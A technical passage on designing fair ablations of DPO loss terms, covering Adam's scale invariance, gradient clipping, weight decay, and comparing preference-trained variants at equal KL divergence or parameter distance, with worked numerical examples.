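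Suppose the chosen half of the DPO loss pushes one parameter up by 3 and the rejected half pushes it down by 2. Removing the rejected half raises the net push from 1 to 3, but Adam cancels this difference in size. If the rejected half pushes down by 4 instead, removing it changes the net push from −1 to 3. Adam again cancels the threefold difference in size, but the parameter still moves in the opposite direction from before.

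Elich and colleagues rescaled the task losses in a small network with a shared part and a separate output part for each of two tasks. When they froze the shared part, Adam made the same updates to the output parts as with the original losses. When they trained the shared part too, the updates no longer matched, because rescaling had changed the losses' relative weights in the shared gradients. Giving each task its own Adam optimizer restored the match. In preference training, the chosen and rejected halves normally share all the trained parameters, and one optimizer updates them.

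A comparison at one learning rate can therefore still be misleading under Adam. On a small test problem with competing losses, Elich and colleagues compared simply adding the losses with CAGrad, a method that adjusts conflicting gradients. At a learning rate of 0.001, which the original comparison had used, CAGrad reached the best solution from every starting point within 57,700 updates, while simple addition did not do so within 100,000. At 0.01, simple addition needed 9,015 updates and CAGrad needed 11,239. Simple addition was also slightly faster at 0.1.

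### Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy

Adam's average step also depends on how consistent the gradient is from batch to batch. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, separate each parameter's update into a direction, given by the sign of m, and a size, given by the learning rate times this factor:

1 / √(1 + (noise/signal)²)

The signal is the gradient's average across batches, and the noise is its standard deviation. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, m settles around 1 and v around 1² + 3² = 10, so the average step is about 1/√10, or 0.32, times the learning rate. If the noise is 1 instead, v settles around 2 and the average step is about 0.71 times the learning rate.

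Suppose a parameter's gradient averages 1, and a loss term adds noise to it without changing that average. If deleting the term lowers the gradient's standard deviation from 3 to 1, the average step stays the same under plain gradient descent but becomes 2.2 times as long under Adam.

These figures assume that the gradient's distribution stays roughly constant over the thousand or so updates that v averages over, that noise is independent between batches, and that epsilon is negligible. They describe the average movement. Typical updates would be larger, about 0.38 and 0.73 times the learning rate in the two cases, because m also fluctuates, but part of that movement cancels out over time.

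Kingma and Ba consider it desirable to take smaller steps when the gradient is noisy, because its direction is then less reliable. With normally distributed noise, a single batch gives the right sign about 63% of the time when the noise is three times the signal, and about 84% when they are equal. Kingma and Ba also note that the signal usually weakens near an optimum, so Adam's steps shrink there. If deleting a term changes how soon training approaches an optimum, it also changes when the steps start to shrink.

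More recent work describes Adam similarly. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) interprets Adam's two averages as running estimates of the gradient's mean and variance, with an effective step that shrinks when noise dominates. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) contrasts Adam with Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient and moves every parameter by a fixed amount. That paper focuses on versions of Adam whose two averages decay at the same rate, unlike the defaults above.

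In DPO, deleting the rejected half could change both the signal and the noise. For example, suppose the chosen half pushes a parameter up by 4 on average, the rejected half pushes it down by 3, and each has independent noise of 3. The full loss has a signal of 1 and noise of about 4.2, so Adam's average step is 0.23 times the learning rate. Without the rejected half, the signal is 4 and the noise is 3, so the average step is 0.80 times the learning rate, which is 3.5 times as long. Under plain gradient descent, the average step would be four times as long, so Adam removes little of the difference.

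But the two responses answer the same prompt, so their noise may largely cancel when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other. If it canceled completely, the full loss would have an average step equal to the learning rate, and deleting the rejected half would shorten that step by 20%. None of these papers measured the effect of deleting a loss term, so it remains uncertain whether the step would grow or shrink in real preference training, and by how much.

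Batch size matters too, because noise falls with the square root of the number of independent examples in a batch. With batches nine times as large, noise levels of 3 and 1 would become 1 and 0.33, and the average steps would be 0.71 and 0.95 times the learning rate. The deletion would then lengthen steps by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.2.

### Factors that change during training

Adam cancels a factor exactly only when the factor is constant. Elich and colleagues point out that changes in loss weights don't cancel fully, because Adam's averages still contain gradients computed with the old weights. With default settings, the gradient average m mostly reflects about the last 10 updates and the squared-gradient average v the last 1,000, so m adjusts much sooner.

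Suppose a steady gradient suddenly falls to a tenth of its size. After 50 updates, m has almost fully adjusted but v has barely changed, so Adam's step is about 0.11 times the learning rate. The step recovers to 0.16 times the learning rate after 1,000 updates and 0.41 after 3,000. One pass through 36,000 preference pairs in batches of 24 takes 1,500 updates, so a short fine-tuning run could end well before Adam has compensated.

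A gradual decline in the gradient has a smaller effect. If the gradient halves every 3,000 updates, Adam's step settles at about 0.74 times the learning rate. If a steady gradient suddenly grows tenfold, Adam's steps briefly reach about five times the learning rate. Everett and colleagues note that Adafactor, a relative of Adam, limits the size of its updates to keep training stable when the average of squared gradients is out of date.

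The DPO weight is a factor of this kind, and how fast it declines depends on which terms the loss keeps. Adam partly compensates for the decline shared across the dataset, so it keeps moving the model after the gradients have become small, when plain gradient descent would have nearly stopped. It doesn't compensate for differences in weight between pairs, because those change each pair's share of the gradient.

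### Gradient clipping

Many training programs also clip gradients. Global-norm clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a set maximum, without changing its direction. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the full loss has a gradient norm of 4, clipping reduces the norm to 1. If deleting a term lowers the original norm from 4 to 0.8, clipping leaves the gradient unchanged.

Under SGD without clipping, deleting the term makes the step 80% shorter. With clipping at a maximum norm of 1, the full loss's gradient norm falls from 4 to 1 while the reduced loss's stays at 0.8, so the step is only 20% shorter. If both norms exceeded 1, the two steps would have equal length. Under SGD, clipping can therefore hide most of a change in scale, but how much depends on how the norms compare with the maximum.

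Under Adam, clipping every full-loss gradient from 4 to 1 would make no difference, because Adam cancels the constant factor of one quarter. Real gradient norms vary between batches, though, so the clipping factor varies too. Suppose the full-loss norm alternates between 2 and 6, while the reduced-loss norm alternates between 0.4 and 1.2. The averages are still 4 and 0.8. For a parameter whose gradient always has the same sign and rises and falls with the norm, Adam's average steps are:

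| Loss | Without clipping | With clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.89 times the learning rate | 1.00 times the learning rate |
| Reduced loss | 0.89 times the learning rate | 0.92 times the learning rate |

Clipping reduces all the full-loss gradients to the same norm but affects only half of the reduced-loss ones. Because the clipping threshold is fixed, Adam's updates depend on gradient scale again. The difference is only 8% in this example, but clipping also reduces the influence of batches with unusually large gradients, and it would do this much more often with the full loss.

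Kruzhilov notes that clipping can also raise beta_crit, since it shrinks the gradients that enter Adam's averages. This should rarely matter at ordinary values of beta, because with 33 million trained parameters, the typical parameter's gradient is still far above epsilon after the full gradient is clipped to a norm of 1.

Gao and colleagues needed clipping to keep some of their largest runs stable at high learning rates. Clipping substantially affected their results at a fixed compute budget, but not when they trained to convergence. Fine-tuning runs usually stop after a set number of updates, so the fixed-budget result is probably more relevant.

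### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero. One way to apply it is to add an L2 penalty to the loss, which adds a coefficient times the parameter to each parameter's gradient. AdamW instead uses decoupled decay, which computes Adam's update from the loss without the penalty and separately subtracts the learning rate times the coefficient times the parameter.

Under plain gradient descent, the two methods produce the same update. However, halving the original loss and doubling the learning rate no longer reproduces the original run, because doubling the learning rate also doubles the decay. The researcher would also have to halve the decay coefficient.

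Under Adam, the methods differ. Suppose a parameter has a value of 0.02 and the coefficient is 0.01, so the penalty adds 0.0002 to its gradient. If the rest of the loss contributes 0.001, the penalty makes up a sixth of the total gradient. If deleting a term lowers that contribution to 0.0002, the penalty makes up half. The same would happen if the researcher divided the rest of the loss by five without changing the penalty, so Adam doesn't cancel even this simple rescaling. If the rest of the loss contributes nothing, Adam enlarges the penalty's gradient into a full step, and the parameter moves toward zero by about the learning rate at each update.

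Decoupled decay avoids this problem because the decay never enters Adam's averages. Rescaling the loss therefore changes neither Adam's step nor the decay. Deleting a loss term also leaves the decay rate the same, but if Adam's step changes, the decay may become larger or smaller relative to it. The decay is very small at typical fine-tuning learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a coefficient of 0.01, it shrinks parameters by about 0.0015% over 1,500 updates.

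Decay's effect on displacement also depends on which parameters are trained. In full fine-tuning, decay pulls the parameters toward zero, not toward their values in the reference model. With LoRA, setting the added parameters to zero restores the reference model, so decay reduces displacement. The type of decay is easy to overlook in a configuration file because the same PyTorch weight-decay setting adds a penalty to the gradient by default in Adam but applies decoupled decay in AdamW.

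The table shows what each setting cancels. Each row assumes no clipping or weight decay, a negligible epsilon and a constant rescaling factor, unless otherwise noted.

| Optimizer setting | Rescaling the whole loss | Removing a term |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Nothing cancels; the gradient part of each step changes by the same factor | Nothing cancels; step length and direction can both change |
| SGD, with clipping at every update in both runs | Cancels | Step lengths match, but directions can differ |
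| SGD, with clipping at some updates | Partly cancels | Part of the change in length cancels |
| Adam | Cancels | The overall change in scale cancels; changes in composition and noise remain |
| Adam, with gradients near or below epsilon | Partly cancels, or hardly at all | Part or all of the change in scale also remains |
| Adam, with a factor that changes during training | Partly cancels, after a delay | Changes in the DPO weight also remain for a time |
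| Adam, with clipping at some updates | Partly cancels | Clipping may affect the two runs differently |
| Adam, with an L2 penalty in the loss | Cancels only if the penalty changes by the same factor | The penalty's share of the gradient can also change |
| AdamW, with decoupled decay | Cancels | Same as Adam; the decay rate doesn't change |

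## Comparing variants at equal KL divergence from the reference model

Even under Adam, two variants trained with the same settings can end up at different distances from the reference model. To compare them at equal distance, a researcher has to measure how far each one moved. The training loss is a poor substitute for that measurement, even though it is already logged.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset for six epochs, using SGD and four random seeds per setting. The second setting doubled beta and halved the learning rate:

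| Final result | Beta 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict accuracy per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses were almost identical, but one model's KL divergence was about three times the other's, and its length-adjusted win rate was about 14 percentage points lower.

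The DPO loss doesn't reveal this difference because it depends only on beta times the preference margin. A margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. At first, the margins in the two runs grew at about the same rate, so the loss fell faster in the run with the larger beta. That run's updates then shrank sooner, and the other run reached the same loss while moving much further from the reference model.

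In similar pairs of runs, Kruzhilov found KL ratios of about 10 on the HelpSteer3 dataset and 6 to 8 with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. On the noisier HH-RLHF data, the loss curves didn't fully coincide. The runs in each pair had the same loss terms but different betas and learning rates. Deleting a term changes the loss function, so loss values are even less comparable between runs with and without the term.

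### How to measure the KL divergence

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the researcher first has to choose a direction. One direction averages over the fine-tuned model's responses, the other over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives a group of bad responses a total probability of 1%, and training cuts this to 0.001% without changing the relative probabilities of responses inside or outside the group. The KL divergence is 0.010 when averaged over the fine-tuned model's responses and 0.059 when averaged over the reference model's.

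The direction of the KL divergence could therefore decide which variant seems to have moved further. The rejected term in DPO is meant to make some responses less likely, and averaging over the reference model's responses gives such decreases more weight. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's responses matches the penalty from which DPO is derived, so it is the natural default in preference training.

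Papers should state which model generated the responses, because the literature names the two directions of KL divergence inconsistently. Kruzhilov calls the average over the fine-tuned model's responses "forward" KL, while *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) associates DPO with "reverse" KL.

The KL divergence of every variant needs to be measured on the same prompts, preferably ones held out from training. Kruzhilov used the first 256 validation prompts and generated eight responses to each. A model can stay close to the reference model on these prompts and still change a lot on others, so a study of lost abilities may need a second set of prompts.

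The measured KL also depends on the sampling settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured it on responses sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens at each position. This is reasonable for comparing variants with each other, but the values may not be comparable with those from unrestricted sampling.

Measuring KL divergence per token or per response can change which model ranks as closer to the reference. A model with a KL of 0.10 per token and an average response of 200 tokens has a KL per response of about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model with 0.08 per token and 400-token responses has about 32 nats. The KL penalty behind DPO applies to whole responses, but per-token values are easier to compare across tasks, so it's best to report both, along with the average response length. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026)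 found that most of the fine-tuning settings it tested stayed within a KL of 0.3 per token of the starting model.

The simplest estimator samples responses from the fine-tuned model and averages this quantity:

log p(response) − log q(response)

The estimator log(p/q), where p and q are the response's probabilities under the fine-tuned and reference models, is unbiased but noisy. In the earlier example with two possible answers, where fine-tuning moved the probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the true KL divergence is 0.37, but a single sample gives 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 320 independent samples.

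Noise can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for the true KL divergence. One of Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs had an estimate of −0.0033 per token after the first epoch. The eight responses to each prompt aren't independent, so the standard error should be calculated from the 256 prompt averages, not from all 2,048 responses as if they were independent.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy method. It still samples responses, but at each position it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and it adds up the results. This estimator is also unbiased, its variance is no higher, and it can't be negative. In the two-answer example, if each answer is a single token, it gives 0.37 every time. For longer responses the estimate still varies somewhat, because the value at each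 position depends on the tokens sampled before it.

The faster the score changes with KL, the more precise the KL estimate needs to be. If the win rate rises by 2 points for every 0.1 of KL, an error of 0.02 in matching the variants' KL shifts the comparison by only 0.4 points.

### Three ways to match variants

The method that needs the least compute is to save checkpoints during one run of each variant and compare those with similar KL divergence. Sometimes no checkpoints match. In the UltraFeedback pair, the run with a beta of 0.01 had reached a KL divergence of 0.47 per token at its first measurement, after half an epoch, while the other run never exceeded 0.28 in six epochs. In other cases, several checkpoints could match the same target. In one of Kruzhilov's HH-RLHF runs, KL went from 2.69 to 2.13 and back to 2.63 over three epochs.

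A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model because it has seen fewer examples and its learning rate is still high. Most schedules lower the learning rate toward zero by the end, and the smaller steps partly average out the noise that recent batches add to the model's displacement. A mid-run checkpoint may therefore score lower than a finished model at the same KL, which biases the comparison against whichever variant moves faster.

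A second method is to train each variant to a chosen KL. The researcher can stop training when the variant reaches the target, but this again leaves the schedule unfinished. Adding a KL penalty and adjusting its coefficient lets the schedule finish, but the penalty is a new term in every variant and may interact with the one under study. A cleaner option is to repeat the full run at different learning rates until one run finishes near the target. Changing beta instead would also change how the loss weights different pairs, and under SGD a lower beta can move the model either more or less.

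In the third method, the researcher trains each variant to completion at several learning rates and plots each finished model's score against its KL divergence. Each variant's Pareto frontier is the set of its models for which no other model of the same variant has both a higher score and a lower KL. The researcher then compares the frontiers wherever their KL ranges overlap.

Comparing frontiers is the safest method because the result doesn't depend on a single KL target. One variant may lead at a KL of 0.1 and trail at 0.5, and matching at only one of those values would miss the reversal. Frontiers also show when two variants barely overlap in KL, in which case a fair match requires more runs. Every point on a frontier comes from a run that finished its schedule.

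Frontiers are also biased, because their best points are partly due to luck. Suppose all settings of a variant are equally good, and each run's win rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what Kruzhilov saw between seeds. The best of four runs would overstate the variant's true win rate by about 2.1 points on average, and the best of twelve by about 3.3. Each variant should therefore get the same number of settings and seeds. Averaging over seeds before picking the best points reduces the bias, and rerunning those points with new seeds removes most of what remains.

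### One gap that disappears and one that stays

In this invented example, a researcher deletes a term and trains the full and reduced losses at four learning rates. The last two columns are two possible outcomes for the reduced loss:

| Learning rate | Full loss | Reduced loss, outcome A | Reduced loss, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | KL 0.10, win rate 51% | KL 0.05, win rate 47% | KL 0.10, win rate 48% |
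| 0.0000005 | KL 0.20, win rate 56% | KL 0.10, win rate 51% | KL 0.20, win rate 51% |
| 0.000001 | KL 0.40, win rate 59% | KL 0.20, win rate 56% | KL 0.40, win rate 53% |
| 0.000002 | KL 0.80, win rate 55% | KL 0.40, win rate 59% | KL 0.80, win rate 50% |

At a fixed learning rate of 0.0000005, deleting the term costs 5 points in both outcomes. An ordinary ablation couldn't tell them apart.

In outcome A, the reduced loss has the same win rate as the full loss at KL values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. So the removed term helped only by moving the model further from the reference, and doubling the learning rate has the same effect.

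In outcome B, the reduced loss scores 3 points below the full loss at a KL of 0.10, 5 points below at 0.20 and 6 points below at 0.40. No learning rate in the sweep closes the gap, so how far the model moved from the reference can't explain it. The runs at 0.80 are off both frontiers, because the runs at 0.40 score higher and stay closer to the reference.

### Removing the KL penalty

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early study of this kind, varied the KL penalty itself. It used reinforcement learning to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to score well on a reward model of the same size, called the proxy. A separate 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges, both supplying the preferences used to train the proxy and scoring the results.

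At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so Gao and colleagues compare it to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, so a researcher who judged the models by the proxy would have credited the penalty with an improvement that didn't appear in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also itself restrains the model from moving far from its recent versions, which may have reduced the explicit penalty's effect.

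They also found a simple formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy reward model. The score rises with KL and then falls as the fine-tuned model starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

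That paper also added a response-length correction to the loss, and this did change the frontier between KL and win rate, so some loss terms do more than move a model along a fixed curve. The correction didn't stop the win rate from falling at high KL and may have made the fall worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer law that also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It held both for choosing the best of several responses and for tilting the reference model's probabilities toward high-reward responses. Neither procedure resembles removing a term from a fine-tuning loss, so the law doesn't establish whether variants with and without a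 term share a frontier.

In later studies of supervised fine-tuning, the penalty looks more useful than Gao and colleagues found. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty to LoRA fine-tuning. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned the new task slightly better than without the penalty and forgot substantially less. Combining the penalty with data that resembled the model's original training data cut forgetting more than sevenfold, with no loss of learning.

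The penalty could have improved both learning and forgetting just by stopping training earlier, if the unpenalized model had trained past its best point. Otherwise, stopping earlier might be expected to reduce learning along with forgetting. Only a frontier for each variant would show whether the penalty did more than stop training earlier.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding, then measured changes in behaviors such as refusing harmful requests and giving truthful answers. Without a penalty, scores moved up or down by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 reduced this to 4.3, 3.8 and 2.3 points. The penalty pulled the models back toward their original behavior even where fine-tuning had improved it.

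Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work as well as the penalty, because much of the shift had already happened by the time the models learned the task. This timing is indirect evidence that the penalty has a different effect from early stopping, but they didn't compare penalized and unpenalized models at equal KL.

### Frontiers for preference losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues drew frontiers for eight preference losses, including DPO. Four are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected response's score separately.

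For each loss, they tried at least six values of beta and usually up to four learning rates, then kept the best learning rate for each beta. On Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses reached higher length-adjusted win rates at their best points, in line with their tuned win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On Llama 3.2 3B, the frontiers were not clearly separated on either UltraFeedback or summaries of Reddit posts.

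When the intervals overlap, the frontiers give little support to large claims for any one loss. The losses may still not be equally good, since a real difference of a few points could also produce overlapping intervals.

Keeping only the best-scoring learning rate could affect the shape of the frontiers, because it may discard a run that scored slightly lower but stayed much closer to the reference model. The frontiers for losses that don't use a reference model also cover a different range, since they didn't start near a KL of zero even at high beta.

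The eight losses also differ in more than one term, so the experiment doesn't test the removal of a single term. The same procedure would work for such a test, with the full and reduced losses as two of the methods.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal KL

Frontiers can also show how a method produces its benefit. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked in *RL's Razor* why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robotics task. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

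When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence from the original model, most of the difference between the two methods disappeared. They measured KL on prompts from the new task, averaging over the original model's outputs. In a small image-classification experiment, models trained with either method fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models, a similar curve explained 71%.

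Shenfeld and colleagues tested this further in the small experiment, where the network had to label digits as odd or even and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Many different sets of labels were therefore perfect, and the researchers calculated the set closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage thus seems to come from finding solutions close to the original model, which supervised training can also do with the right data.

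They also separated the effects of two features of reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own responses and usually lowers the probability of incorrect ones. Methods that trained on the model's own responses stayed closer to the original model whether or not they lowered the probability of incorrect responses. For ablations of DPO's rejected term, this suggests that the source of the responses may affect how far the model moves more than lowering the probability of rejected responses does. But DPO normally trains on responses collected in advance, so the result may not carry over.

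*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line in KL would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Models with a larger KL didn't always forget more. The paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, and noise in that estimate would weaken the correlation, but the gap between 27% and 71% is large enough to cast doubt on whether KL alone determines forgetting.

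*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a simplified classification model, supervised training on correct answers also taught the model their style, which shifted the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoided the problem because it rewarded all correct answers equally. The analysis covers only a linear model with one-token outputs, so it shows that this interference can happen but doesn't establish how common it is in practice.

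### The objection that KL is a result of the term

Matching on KL can remove the benefit a researcher wants to measure, because part of a term's effect on the score may come through displacement. A researcher who compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning only at equal KL might conclude that the two cause about the same amount of forgetting. But reinforcement learning would still be the better choice for a developer who needs a certain accuracy on the new task, because it reaches that accuracy with less displacement.

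Matching KL can also introduce a bias. Suppose a run with the full loss reaches a KL of 0.3, with 0.2 from more accurate answers, which the term under study teaches, and 0.1 from longer answers. Without the term, only the 0.1 from longer answers remains. If the researcher then raises the learning rate until the run without the term also reaches a KL of 0.3, the added 0.2 comes entirely from even longer answers.

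Now suppose the judge adds 2 points for each 0.1 of KL that comes from changes in accuracy and 3 points for each 0.1 that comes from changes in length. The model trained with the full loss gains 7 points over the reference model, and the model trained with the reduced loss gains 9. At equal KL, the reduced-loss model scores 2 points higher, even though the removed term adds 4 points when length is held equal.

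This can happen because KL measures how much a model has changed, regardless of whether the change is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats per response for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to achieve a similar improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized a model.

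Preference training often increases KL divergence from the reference model by changing response length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback pair, adjusting for length reduced the gap in win rates from 20 points to 14.

Selecting individual runs by their KL can also bias the comparison. If full-loss runs average a KL of 0.4 and reduced-loss runs average 0.2, choosing runs near 0.3 picks full-loss runs that moved unusually little and reduced-loss runs that moved unusually far. Whatever made those runs unusual may also have affected their scores.

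### Replies to the objection

The bias from selecting unusual runs is the easiest to avoid. A researcher can average KL and score over all seeds at each learning rate, then compare the variants' curves of mean score against mean KL. This avoids selecting runs by the KL they happened to reach.

A comparison at equal KL leaves out any benefit that a loss term produces by moving the model further from the reference model. This matters less if the paper also reports the gap at fixed settings, because comparing the two gaps can help show how the term works. In outcome A of the invented example, the gap is 5 points at a fixed learning rate and 0 points at equal KL, which shows that the term worked by moving the model further. For a developer who wants to limit displacement, the score at a given KL is the relevant result anyway.

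Frontiers can also be used to compare the KL at which each variant reaches a fixed score. In outcome B, the full loss reaches 51% at a KL of 0.10, while the reduced loss reaches it only at 0.20. This comparison still shows the benefit of a term that achieves the same score with less movement from the reference model. When the concern is forgetting, the variants should be compared at equal accuracy on the new task, as in the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues.

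Even with these steps, variants with equal KL can differ from the reference model in different ways. The best available remedy is to measure how each variant changed. Researchers can report response length and a length-adjusted score next to each KL value, and repeat the KL estimate on prompts unrelated to the training data. If the variants match in KL but one writes responses twice as long, researchers can compare them again at similar lengths. However, the loss term also affects length, so matching on length raises the same objection as matching on KL.

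## Comparing variants at equal parameter distance or equal update size

Researchers can compute the distance between two sets of parameters exactly from the saved weights, whereas estimating KL divergence can take thousands of sampled responses. They can also equalize the size of the updates during training. The main drawback of matching parameter distance is that two models equally far from the reference model can still behave very differently.

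### Four quantities to equalize

A researcher can match variants on any of these:

- distance, the length of the straight line from the reference model's parameters to the fine-tuned model's;
- path length, the sum of the lengths of all the updates;
- gradient norm, before the optimizer acts on the gradient;
- update norm, the length of the step after the optimizer has acted, which is the effective step size.

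Two runs with the same path length can end at different distances from their starting points. Suppose a model has two parameters and takes four updates of length 1, for a path length of 4. If all four updates point the same way, the model ends 4 units from its starting point. If two point right and two point up, it ends 2.83 units away, and if they alternate between right and left, it ends where it began. Over 1,500 updates of equal length in random directions, a large model would end only about 39 update lengths from the start. Deleting a loss term can therefore change the distance even when every update keeps its length.

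A single total distance can also hide differences between layers. In one fine-tuning experiment, *NormTune* (2026) found that the most-changed layer moved about six times as far as the least-changed one. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) divides each layer's distance by the norm of its original weights, which makes layers easier to compare. Variants trained from the same reference model share those original weights, so dividing by their norm doesn't change which variant moved a given layer further.

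Researchers should compute distances from the stored weights, because rounding can erase small updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, erased many updates that 32-bit training preserved.

### How to match each quantity

To match gradient norms, the researcher computes both gradients on the same batch at every update and rescales the reduced loss's gradient:

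matched gradient = reduced gradient · (norm of full gradient / norm of reduced gradient)

A cheaper version measures the ratio once, at the start, and multiplies the reduced loss by that constant throughout.

To match update norms, the researcher rescales the optimizer's output step. *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (Agarwal, Anil and colleagues, 2020) introduced this technique, called grafting, to compare optimizers. Grafting takes the length of each step from one optimizer and the direction from another. On an image-classification task, accuracy was about 65% when AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, set the step length, regardless of which optimizer set the direction. AdaGrad's directions reached 73.7% with step lengths from SGD or Adam, so most of AdaGrad's apparent weakness came from its step lengths.

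For a loss ablation, the two steps come from the two losses:

new parameters = old parameters + (length of full-loss step / length of reduced-loss step) · reduced-loss step

With Adam, this requires two sets of running averages, one for each loss. A simpler option is to record the update norms during the full-loss run and reuse them in the reduced-loss run, which also makes the path lengths equal.

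Agarwal and colleagues mostly matched update size separately for each layer. In a translation experiment, this let SGD's directions perform about as well as AdaGrad, while a single correction for the whole network did not. But in an ablation, matching each layer also removes any effect the loss term had by shifting movement from one layer to another.

To match distance, the researcher can stop each run at a target or, preferably, repeat full runs at different learning rates, as when matching on KL. Another option is to shrink or stretch the finished model's displacement:

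scaled parameters = reference parameters + s · (fine-tuned parameters − reference parameters)

If the full-loss model moved 2 units and the reduced-loss model moved 3, scaling the reduced-loss model's update by s = 2/3 makes the distances equal. This takes almost no compute, but no training run produced the resulting model.

### Which methods still work under Adam

Because Adam cancels constant changes in gradient scale, some of these methods do much less under Adam than under SGD:

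| Method | Under SGD | Under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the gradient by one constant | Matches the first step | Does almost nothing |
| Rescale the gradient at every update | Matches every step | Changes how much each batch counts in Adam's averages, but doesn't match the steps |
| Rescale the step after the optimizer | Matches every step | Matches every step |
| Match the final distance | Matches the endpoint | Matches the endpoint |

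Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, used the first method in language-model training. They trained a small model on its own responses, with a stronger model's token probabilities as the target. The standard loss gives little weight to tokens the small model is already confident about, so they replaced it with one that gives them more weight. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 51.8.

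The new loss had a 23% larger gradient norm at the start of training, so Cao and colleagues also trained with the loss multiplied by 0.8145. That run scored 52.6, which they took as evidence that larger steps could not fully explain the gain. But they used Adam and clipped gradients to a norm of 1. Both largely cancel a constant factor in the loss, so the rescaled run should have been almost the same as the unscaled one.

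Their other, more informative measurement was how much one optimizer update changed the log probabilities of sampled tokens. Before any rescaling, this change differed by only 2% between the two losses, so the first steps were already about equal in size, although later steps could still have differed.

### Measuring distance with LoRA

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, c · B · A, where c is a fixed scaling factor. B and A affect the model's outputs only through this product, so multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the model unchanged but changes the distance measured on B and A separately. The correct distance is the norm of the change in c · B · A, a product that starts at zero in standard LoRA.

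The researcher can calculate this norm without building the full matrix:

norm of (c · B · A) = |c| · √trace((BᵀB) · (AAᵀ))

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a LoRA rank of 16, both matrices in the trace are only 16 by 16. The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared norms over all the adapted matrices.

Update norms need the same care. If one update changes B by dB and A by dA, the product changes by:

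dB · A + B · dA + dB · dA

In LoRA, the change to the weights is proportional to the product BA, so the same step in B changes the weights more when A is larger. Two variants with equal update norms in the LoRA factors can therefore change the weights by different amounts.

### Two matched experiments from other fields

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient size could explain an effect of the loss in models that forecast many kinds of numerical data. When the loss is the squared error in the original units, a series with values 10 times as large gets 100 times the weight in the gradient.

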